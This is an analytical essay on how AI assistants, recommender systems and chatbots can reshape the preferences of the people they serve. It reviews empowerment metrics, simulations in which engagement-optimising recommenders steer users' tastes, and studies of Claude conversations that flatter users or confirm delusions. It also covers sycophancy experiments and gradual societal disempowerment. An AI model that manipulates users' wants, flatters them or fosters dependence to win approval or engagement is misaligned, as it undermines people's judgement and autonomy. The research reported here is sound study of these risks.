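In a small simulation, a robot that followed this metric fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, without information about which square the human wanted to reach. This shows that an assistant can be useful without estimating what anyone wants, at least in a grid with one simulated human.

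Using a fixed range of goals has drawbacks. If Leo develops an allergy to clay dust, W still counts pottery as a full option. That is defensible if W measures what he could do, but it means that a fall in W is not always a harm. The result also depends on how the designer divides up the goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, concede that the metric becomes distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. To avoid having to choose the divisions, they suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. That could bring the distortion back, because a world in which Leo has one Spanish textbook is a different state from a world in which he has another.

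### Freezing the baseline

An auditor needs a record of the past, but an assistant that chooses its actions by W doesn't, because it can compare the future in which it keeps the pottery place with the one in which it gives the place up. Heitzig and Potham (2026) mention two possible constraints: long-term human power must never decrease, or it must never fall below its starting level. They warn that either might be impossible to satisfy, and they analyse an assistant that maximises power without such a constraint.

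Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, takes as the baseline what the person could have attained at the start without the AI, and subtracts what the person can now expect. He values both by the person's initial wants. Reduced to Leo's single choice, the index is 10 − 6 = 4. It stays at 4 after Leo adapts, because his new ratings never enter the calculation. Extra Spanish classes don't change it either.

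The index also records a loss when the assistant never mentions the pottery course, since Leo could have attained 10 and gets 6. But it may overstate the assistant's effect. Oberman assumes that the person without the AI would have chosen perfectly, so the index attributes the loss to the assistant even if Leo would never have discovered the course on his own.

But the index depends on one set of wants. If the assistant got Leo into pottery and closed every other course to him, the index would be 10 − 10 = 0, while his empowerment would fall from 2 bits to zero. Oberman's broader definition of power, which covers what a person can guarantee under every possible set of wants, would register that loss.

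Oberman rejects POWER partly because it requires a distribution over reward functions, whereas he assumes that the person has one set of wants. He leaves for future work the case in which the AI changes those wants. He also acknowledges that the index compares people with their unassisted selves indefinitely, even though their unassisted skills may fade with disuse.

His model shows why an auditor should also avoid ending a test too early. An adviser influences only the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows its advice, but its messages can increase that fraction. Suppose Leo starts by following the assistant 10% of the time. In each round, its messages bring a tenth of his remaining behaviour into line with its advice, while 2% of his existing reliance fades. After ten rounds he follows it about 63% of the time. In Oberman's own example, an adviser rewarded by approval does best by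 never cultivating reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but by cultivating it in sessions of sixteen, so the problem would not show up in a fifteen-round test.

An auditor who has no early measurement still can't use a frozen baseline. The college would have to record the courses and Leo's interest in them before he started using the assistant, or find similar students who never used it.

### Modelling what Leo would find

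Heitzig and Potham's metric can also detect when an option is still available but hard to find. V(g) comes from a model of how people behave, which can include their habits and the limits of what they know. If Leo has only a 20% chance of finding the pottery course when the assistant doesn't list it, W is log₂ (3 + 0.2²), or 1.60 bits, which is close to the 1.58 bits he would have if the course were gone.

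However, V(g) is the probability that Leo would succeed if he were pursuing pottery. Someone who already wanted to make pots might ask the assistant directly and have a 90% chance of finding the course. W would then be log₂ (3 + 0.9²), or 1.93 bits, almost the full 2. Leo may never ask, because the idea doesn't occur to him. To capture that, the model would need to include how likely he is to consider pottery.

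*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related argument, that nobody can judge empowerment from external states alone. On this view, to preserve a person's options, a system also needs a model of how the interaction affects their beliefs and preferences, so that it avoids narrowing what they can think of or care about. The paper identifies the missing part but doesn't give a number for Leo's case.

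Listing every course would not solve the problem, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person picks the intended option from a menu of k options with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means a more careful chooser. The best menu size is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, that is about 19 options for a careful chooser (β = 3) and three or four for a careless one (β = 1.5).

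If Leo is the careless chooser, the correction for overload creates a new problem, because W barely changes when he loses pottery. He picks the course he means to pick 60% of the time from a menu of four and 69% of the time from a menu of three. W is 0.521 bits with four courses and 0.520 with three. Eight separate courses would lower W to 0.29, so the correction at least removes the incentive to pad the menu.

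The metric also gives the same score to a menu of three courses with pottery and a menu of three without it, because every goal counts equally. To decide which three to show, the assistant needs some idea of what Leo wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest that an assistant could weight the possible goals by a changing estimate of the person's actual goals, and that designers could adjust how quickly it learns and unlearns. But if it learns from what Leo wants after he has adapted, it will stop counting the loss of pottery. A designer could avoid this by having the assistant sort the menu by Leo's present wants, while the auditor scores what he can reach using a fixed range of goals that the assistant can't update.

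W depends on the assistant's model of the world and of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. If the assistant's model wrongly implies that Leo would find the pottery course by himself, W stays near 2 bits and the assistant has no reason to mention the course.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring deployed systems with records of what users actually obtain. One of their two statistics is the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing. This avoids relying on the assistant's predictions, but adaptation can distort it just as it distorts satisfaction. The records show failures while Leo still asks for pottery, but only successes once he asks only for Spanish. The bound they derive from these statistics assumes that people pursue all possible goals equally often, which is no longer true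 when people have given up on some of them.

An auditor could restore that balance by recruiting testers and assigning them goals at random. If 25 testers try to join each course through the assistant, and nearly all succeed except the 25 assigned pottery, the auditor has found the constraint without asking anyone how satisfied they are. This test would still miss a course that ordinary users never think of, because the testers know what to look for. To find such courses, the auditor could ask users to list the courses they believe they could take and compare their answers with the college's list.

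## Recommender systems that shape the tastes they learn from

Leo's assistant gave up his pottery place once. A recommender system, the software that picks which videos, songs or posts a person sees, makes a smaller decision of the same kind every time Leo opens an app, then adjusts to what he does next.

### How the loop runs

The system chooses a short list of videos from a library too large to browse. Leo picks one, and what he sees and picks may change what he likes. The system records his pick and uses it to choose the next list. The record contains nothing about how he would have responded to videos the system never showed him.

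Suppose Leo likes pottery and cooking videos equally, but his feed starts with 40% pottery. He picks each kind in proportion to how much of it he sees multiplied by how much he likes it. Each week, the system matches the feed to his picks from the week before. If his tastes never changed, he would keep picking pottery 40% of the time and the feed would stay the same. In the table, his tastes instead move halfway towards the mix in his feed each week.

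| Week | Pottery in the feed | Leo's taste for pottery | Pottery among his picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | 43% | 29% |
| 4 | 29% | 39% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 12% |
| 6 | 12% | 27% | 5% |

The recommender system showed a man a narrower range of content, his tastes narrowed in response, and the system then narrowed its recommendations further. Nobody intended to change his tastes, and the system did not benefit from the change. An engineer reading the logs would see him losing interest in pottery and the feed adjusting to match.

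### Why a long-run target can favour steering

The incentives change if engineers train the system to maximise engagement, such as viewing time, over a long period. Suppose Leo watches 50 minutes of pottery videos a day. If the system showed him cooking videos instead, he would watch only 30 minutes a day at first, but after ten days he would be keen enough to watch 80.

| Period that counts | Show him pottery | Show him cooking |
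|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 14 days | 700 minutes | 620 minutes |
| 30 days | 1,500 minutes | 1,900 minutes |

Cooking overtakes pottery on day 17. Software trained to maximise monthly viewing time can arrive at the cooking feed without any concept of a taste, because training favours whichever sequence of videos produces the most viewing. Some tastes lead to more engagement than others, for example because the library has more videos that suit them or because people with strong tastes watch more than people with mild ones.

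Here the target sets the direction of the change, unlike in adaptation to a narrow menu. In the six-week table, Leo drifted towards cooking only because the feed started with slightly more of it, and a feed that started with 60% pottery would have moved him towards pottery. A monthly target rewards the system for moving him towards cooking because that is where the extra minutes are.

The case also falls between two of Elster's categories. Leo's want adjusts to what he is offered without his noticing, as in adaptation. But the offer is chosen for its effect on him, as in manipulation, though not necessarily by a person. The engineers may only have designed the system to increase viewing time. If Leo can still search for pottery videos, measures such as POWER and empowerment will show no loss.

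### The 2022 simulation

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this reasoning on simulated users, whose tastes they could read directly. Tastes and items were both represented as directions on a circle, measured in degrees, and users got the most value from items that matched their taste. They usually chose such items, with some randomness, and were more likely to choose a kind of item if it was common in the feed.

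After each pick, the simulated users moved towards more "convenient" tastes. They weighed how much they would enjoy the feed they now expected with a new taste against how well that taste would fit their present one. The researchers based this rule on an economic theory of chosen preferences. They therefore assumed that users adapt, and used the simulation to study what a recommender would do with such users.

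All the users started near 130 degrees on the circle. The researchers made users more predictable around two other points, which made them easier to engage there. They compared a myopic recommender, which maximised engagement at the next step only, with one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to maximise engagement over the whole run.

Carroll and colleagues also trained versions of both recommenders with a penalty for changing tastes. These versions gave equal weight to how well each pick suited the user's current tastes, the user's starting tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. A recommender could no longer do well just by pleasing tastes it had created. The researchers call changes under a random feed "natural preference shifts".

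| Recommender | Score by users' current tastes | Score by their starting tastes | Score by their "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender drove users into one small region of the circle and got much more engagement than the others. The items users picked were worth nothing by the tastes they started with. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less far. Someone who looked only at current tastes would have ranked the long-run recommender first of the four.

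The penalty worked, but it lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company would notice a drop of about 30%. The penalized score is also a little below the plain myopic score.

In practice nobody can observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past feeds and choices. The model's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the score of the worst one, the long-run recommender. They put its score at 1.28 when measured against users' starting tastes, while the true score was −0.08.

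The simulation shows that a recommender can benefit from changing users' tastes. It cannot show how often real recommenders do, because the researchers chose a set-up in which the long-run recommender would act on that incentive. The "natural" baseline is also less neutral than its name suggests. Under the random feed, users' tastes drifted towards the opposite side of the circle from where the recommenders pushed them. A random feed also reflects the library it draws from. If only 2% of the videos concern pottery, a user who adapts to that feed will lose interest in pottery, and that loss will count as natural.

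### Eight ways to score a person who changes

The penalty combines three sets of tastes without settling which of them should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take up that question. In the standard model of AI decision-making, an action changes the state of the world, s, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge events. An action a can now change both:

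P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. Deciding which behaviour is best therefore requires first choosing which θ's scores to add up.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos. The first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100. If we score each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, the total is positive from the third video onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two possible reward functions. If the best long-run average score after changing the person exceeds the best average without changing them, the optimal policy over a long enough period is to change them. The 17 days in Leo's example are a case of this.

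They compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose wants do the scoring | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old wants, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still allow unwanted influence |
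| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of their wants unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Permits influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

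A system that maximizes initial reward can keep a person in a life he has come to hate, even though it has no obvious incentive to change wants that don't affect its score. The paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who will hate it if he becomes one. The system will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he now scores every step at −10.

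Shortening the period doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait raises engagement today but reduces the user's trust later, so a myopic system uses it even when a system with a longer horizon may avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that most deployed recommenders were still myopic at the time, which makes drift like that in the six-week table a more immediate concern than steering that looks deliberate.

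All eight objectives therefore either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use. ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, would leave the man in London because he opposes moving to Paris, even though he would later be glad of the move. The evidence is a set of small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. A designer who knows that users of a particular app will never face the poet's problem could reasonably choose initial reward.

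### What happened on real platforms

*Constructive Alignment* cites two large experiments on Facebook. In one, changing what 689,003 people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In the other, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American election followed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The second experiment took away everything people do on Facebook, including talking to relatives, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the recommender in particular.

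Naijia Liu and colleagues tested recommendations more directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. Some people got politically balanced recommendations, and others got slanted ones. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in total, the slant had little effect on opinions about policy.

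That is good evidence against the popular idea that a recommender can quickly change people's political views, but much weaker evidence about tastes. Someone can keep the same opinion of the minimum wage while coming to prefer angry videos about it to dull ones, or losing the habit of watching anything else. Experiments with slanted recommendations also test only part of the loop, because they measure how people respond to a given feed but not what happens when a system spends months learning which feeds influence a particular person.

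Small effects are also hard to detect. With 4,500 people in each of two groups, more than any of the four experiments could have had, the smallest difference a conventional test would reliably detect is about 0.06 standard deviations. If a feed moved people by 0.01 standard deviations a week, a one-week experiment would need about 160,000 people per group to detect it, yet over two years that movement would add up to a full standard deviation. But effects may fade as soon as people stop looking at the feed, or stop growing after the first month, so claims of slow drift also need evidence.

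An experiment on the platform X, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, gives some reason to think that a feed algorithm's effects can last after it is turned off. Over seven weeks, people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, while people who switched the other way showed no comparable change. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was off. If researchers had only tested turning the algorithm off, they would have started measuring after it had already influenced people, and might have concluded that it had never mattered.

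An experiment on Spotify by David Holtz and colleagues (2020) may be the most relevant to tastes. People who received personalised podcast recommendations listened to more podcasts than people who were offered popular ones, but each person listened to a narrower range. The difference also appeared in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered, which suggests that the effect went beyond which podcasts people were shown. But a person who has found three podcasts she loves may have less reason to look for a fourth, and that would be learning rather than adaptation.

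Giving all users the same options after a trial makes it easier to tell whether a recommender changed their tastes or only what they saw. A platform could randomly assign new users to a myopic or a long-run recommender for a year, then give both groups an identical, varied feed for a few weeks. If their choices converged at once, the recommenders had mostly changed what people saw. If the long-run group kept choosing a narrower range, their tastes had probably changed too. The bus company's test of restoring the service works the same way, and habit would complicate both.

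### Three responses from alignment research

Much of the research on aligning AI systems with human values has taken people's preferences as the standard. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed adaptive preferences as one problem with using revealed preferences, the preferences that people's choices seem to show. A system that takes Leo's picks as his preferences will treat whatever his feed leaves out as something that doesn't interest him. Gabriel argued for an explicitly moral standard instead, under which the system does what it ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

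Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find this standard hard to apply. They also explain why engineers can't solve the problem with an approach similar to Harsanyi's, which would serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Information corrects mistakes, but Leo may have lost interest in pottery without being mistaken about anything, just as the fox may have lost his taste for grapes.

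Tan and colleagues propose judging a system by the standards of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest asking what a good assistant would do. It would admit uncertainty about what someone values, help them make an informed choice, and let their values grow without manipulating or restricting them. Tan and colleagues point out that companies already do something like this when they train chatbots, by asking raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether the raters personally want it.

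Adaptation should distort such judgements less. After six weeks of cooking videos, Leo might rate his feed nine out of ten but still admit that it isn't varied. The approach is less reliable when adaptation changes the standard itself. People who have grown up with narrow feeds may not think that a good recommender needs to offer variety, just as people brought up to expect little may leave valuable things off a list of capabilities.

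*Constructive Alignment* proposes numerical limits on influence. It compares the wants a person is expected to have with the system, at each time t, with those they would be expected to have under a baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t with the system], E[θ_t under the baseline])

Here d is some measure of distance. The gap may never exceed a cap, δ, and the sum of the gaps over time may not exceed a budget, B. Suppose Leo's taste for pottery would have stayed at 50% under the baseline, and the system holds it at 40%. A cap of 10 points allows this gap, but the weekly gaps would use up a budget of 150 in week 15.

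The formula limits how far wants may be from the baseline, although the paper presents the cap as a limit on how fast they may change. It would allow a jump of 10 points overnight but not a drift of 11 points over five years. The formula also compares averages. If a system were equally likely to push Leo's taste up to 80% or down to 20%, the average would still be 50% and the gap would be zero, even though the system was certain to change him a great deal. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of influence avoids this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes.

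Any such limit has the same faults as its baseline. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's wants already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. An assistant that encouraged Jayamma to want a moulder's job would have used up its budget for changing her wants, even though it was undoing an adaptation. The limits would have let it leave her wants as they were.

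### Wants about wants

Leo might want to like pottery again, or want an app that leaves his tastes alone. Writers on alignment call such wants meta-preferences. If people can say which changes in themselves they would accept, designers might not have to decide for them. The 2024 framework represents meta-preferences only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that people can score changes from one set of wants to another.

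But meta-preferences can adapt too. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system to keep showing him the videos even if he later stops believing them. The system has changed both what he wants to watch and what he wants for his future self. In a more ordinary example from the same paper, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget the instruction and order a burger. She would give the same second instruction whether her doctor had given her good news or the assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, had spent months soothing her worries about her health.

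The experiments on bans offer some indirect evidence about real people. Participants often came to think better of a restriction once it was certain, so attitudes towards a limit can shift as well as attitudes towards the thing it forbids. But this doesn't show that a feed can change what people want to become. The platform experiments don't settle that question either, because they measured moods, opinions and listening.

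When a rule depends on meta-preferences, a long-run system can also increase viewing by changing them. In Leo's 30 days, steering him to cooking added 400 minutes of viewing. If the system may steer him only with his permission, getting that permission could add up to 400 minutes, so training could favour feeds that make him more willing to give it.

*Constructive Alignment* partly avoids this problem because its designers choose most of the limits in advance instead of inferring them from the user. Its test of "reflective endorsement" is more vulnerable. A sequence of events passes if the person does not much regret it at the end, judging by the preferences they have then, and someone who has adapted thoroughly will have no regrets. The paper mentions judging over a longer period as an alternative, but this would help only if the period included a time before the person adapted.

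We could instead record Leo's meta-preferences before he first uses the app and require the system to follow them. This is precommitment, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and it has the same fault as initial reward. If Leo discovers at forty that he loves cooking, the system will still follow the instructions he gave at twenty, which will now work against him.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a stricter test for nudges, under which people should judge the change to be good both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) generalise this test in ParetoUD. A change fails if people approve of it only because it has altered them. The test is reliable only if the earlier judgement is sound, and that judgement may already be adapted. The women in Andhra Pradesh were glad of the campaign for clean water afterwards, but if they had been asked beforehand and had seen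 no need for it, the test would have ruled it out.

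## Chatbot users who approve of disempowering conversations

Pettigrew's test requires a person's approval twice, but companies that run chatbots usually collect it only once, when a user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button during a chat. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared such ratings with the content of the conversations. Users of the chatbot Claude were more likely than usual to approve of conversations in which they risked letting it replace their own judgement.

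Anthropic, which makes Claude, supplied the conversations and employed two of the four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, worked elsewhere. Claude models also classified Claude's own conversations. The researchers published their instructions to the classifiers, but outsiders can't check the results because the conversations are private. The finding about approval is awkward for Anthropic, which gives us some reason to trust it. The low frequencies deserve more caution because they are more convenient for the company.

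### What the researchers counted

Sharma and colleagues consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but be short of time and submit a comment drafted by the chatbot that misstates her view.

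This definition ignores how many options a person has. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that standard, the contented slave might not be disempowered if he knows the gate is locked and his values are his own.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as most requests for coding help, and a larger one rated each type of potential in the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. The frequencies below come from a summary Anthropic published.

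| Type of potential | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Displaced value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Outsourced actions | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

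Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of at least one type, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. In one common pattern, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent its words mostly unchanged, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than fifty times in one conversation. In another, users described being followed or spied on, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

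These frequencies are rough. To check the classifier, the researchers compared its ratings of 50 conversations with a person's. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and came within one level of each other 96% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. A check on 50 conversations also can't rule out small error rates that would have a large effect on the results. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those errors would account for about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases in the sample. The first filter led to undercounting instead, since in a separate test it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe.

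### What the ratings show

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a different sample of 563,612 conversations that users had chosen to rate between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three types.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of rated conversations have moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and that users approve of 85% of those and 80% of the rest. Learning that a user approved of a conversation then raises the probability that it had such potential from 5% to 5.3%. Approval is therefore very weak evidence about whether the user's judgement is being displaced, and it would not work as a safeguard, because approved conversations are slightly more likely to have this potential.

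This doesn't mean that users approved because their judgement was being displaced. People who rely heavily on Claude may be fond of it and rate everything generously. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so people's enjoyment of talking about their relationships doesn't fully explain it. But they had no ratings showing how the same users would have responded to a more reserved answer.

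The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually been disempowered. In the larger sample from December, a user adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it in about 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, a user acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". Among the rated conversations, approval fell well below average when users had acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

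The method partly guarantees that users approve less of conversations in which they acted against their values than of those in which they were misled. People may also eventually notice the first but not the second. The classifier often identified a misaligned action by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. It identified false beliefs partly by compliments such as "you've opened my eyes". Approval also fell for conversations in which users had apparently adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but the researchers had found no confirmed example of this to test the classifier on.

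Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. The overall share of thumbs-up ratings also rose, from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, so anyone who tracked only approval would have seen only improvement. Some of the rise in approval surely did reflect improvement, since the models became more capable. Better models could also explain part of the rise in disempowerment potential, because if fewer people complain about broken code, personal conversations make up more of the ratings. However, potential also rose within the riskiest subjects, which a change in the mix of subjects can't explain. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but it was too gradual for the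 release alone to explain it.

### What the ratings leave open

None of this shows that anyone's options shrank. Sharma and colleagues leave it to future research to study cases where AI narrows the range of actions available to people. Some of the conversations they flagged may have given people more options. For example, a man too shy to write to a woman he likes gains that option with Claude's help, even if the message doesn't sound like him.

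The ratings don't show that anyone's wants changed either. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether a user who asks Claude to write all her messages used to write her own. Most users asked for a verdict or a script from the start. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude complying. A person who enjoys hearing that she is right probably enjoyed it long before she used a chatbot. If so, her approval reflects an ordinary preference for something that may be bad for her, not an adaptive one.

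A related worry is that companies will train chatbots to provide more of whatever users approve of, much as a recommender learns from tastes it has helped to shape. Training often relies on a preference model, software that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from a chatbot, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the model chose from more answers, which gives it more influence over the result. This preference model therefore did little to correct the problem, but it also did not amplify it as raw user approval might have.

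### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Researchers have to randomly assign people to chatbots to find out whether a chatbot's behaviour causes both the approval and the harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

The study first tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. It used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

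In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to either support or criticise them. The table shows how people who got the supportive version differed from those who got the critical one.

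| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for such questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also trusted the supportive chatbot more. They called it objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so they apparently didn't realise it was flattering them.

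Neither chatbot in this comparison was neutral. The researchers told the critical one to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have preferred the supportive chatbot largely because the alternative was so harsh. In the second experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who became surer that they were right may have been right. The first experiment avoids that problem because outside readers had already judged the disputes, but those disputes didn't involve the participants' own relationships.

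The finding has held up in a larger set of studies. Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total in the version published in *Science* and conclude that even one interaction with a sycophantic chatbot can be harmful.

Flattery could also lead to a loss of options. Suppose Leo quarrels with a friend from his Spanish class, and a chatbot assures him that he did nothing wrong. He doesn't apologise and the friendship ends. Leo now has one fewer person to ask for advice, so he asks the chatbot more often, and after a few months he decides that he never liked the friend much anyway. His new view of the friend would be an adaptive preference, and his high rating of the chatbot would hide all of this. But Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended just after the conversation, so we don't know how many later apologised or lost a friend.

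### Wanting a chatbot without benefiting from it

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues describe a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. A separate study with 297 people confirmed that the warmth increased steadily from one version to the next and that the model remained coherent.

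Kirk and colleagues distinguished liking the conversations from wanting more of them. People found the relationship-seeking models appealing immediately, but less so over the month. Even so, they became more attached to the models and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

This is a problem for preference-based measures because two of them give opposite results. As the month goes on, people's desire to keep using the chatbot grows, but they enjoy it less. A company that counts returning users would see the growing desire to use it and miss the decline in enjoyment.

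The trial is also better evidence than the ratings that people's wants changed, because the researchers assigned the models at random and followed the same people over time. But those wants shifted towards something people were getting, so the change is adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense rather than Elster's. Nobody in the trial lost access to their friends, so the trial can't show whether people would come to prefer a chatbot because they had no one else.

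Some of the Claude users may have been in that position. Sharma and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence on Claude, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. That could mean lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots displace other people, or both. Transcripts from a single week can't separate these explanations.

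### When a whole society relies on AI

Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), which applies a similar worry to whole societies. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people. Employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, people lose much of their influence without anyone having to seize it.

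Culture depends on people in the same way. Songs, jokes and moral ideas have survived only when enough people made them, enjoyed them and passed them on, which limits how far a culture can drift from what suits people. If AI systems write, select and circulate most culture, that limit weakens, and ideas could spread without being good for the people who hold them. Kulveit and colleagues add that changes in one area can reinforce changes in another. For example, economic power shapes the stories a society tells about itself, which affect how people vote and what they buy.

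People learn much of what they want from their culture, so a culture that drifted in this way could also make its members content with less influence. Suppose a country's citizens let AI systems run their local councils, and twenty years later they find the idea of standing for election slightly absurd. If surveyed, they would report high satisfaction with local government. Reactance might not protect them, because no one ever forbade them to stand.

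Some evidence supports the early steps. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts. They also cite two 2024 studies which found that AI assistance made people's ideas or writing more alike. But those studies concern individual texts and tasks. AI could also make culture more varied by letting people who can't draw or compose produce things that otherwise wouldn't exist. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns the direction of the pressures, not how strong they will be or how well people will resist them.

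Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that building AI systems to do only what people intend isn't a sufficient safeguard, because the systems can reshape what people intend. In the council example, every step could follow the citizens' wishes at the time. The researchers illustrate the problem with simulations in which software learns to recommend actions and the simulated person loses agency. They conclude that designers should make preserving people's long-term agency a separate goal, and that AI systems will increasingly have to judge which actions preserve it, because people may be unable to.

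Such a goal would have the same problems as in the case of Leo's evening course, where protecting his future options could conflict with what he wanted and the measures of those options were incomplete. But the criticism of intent as a standard seems right, because a system's meeting a standard proves little if the system can change it.

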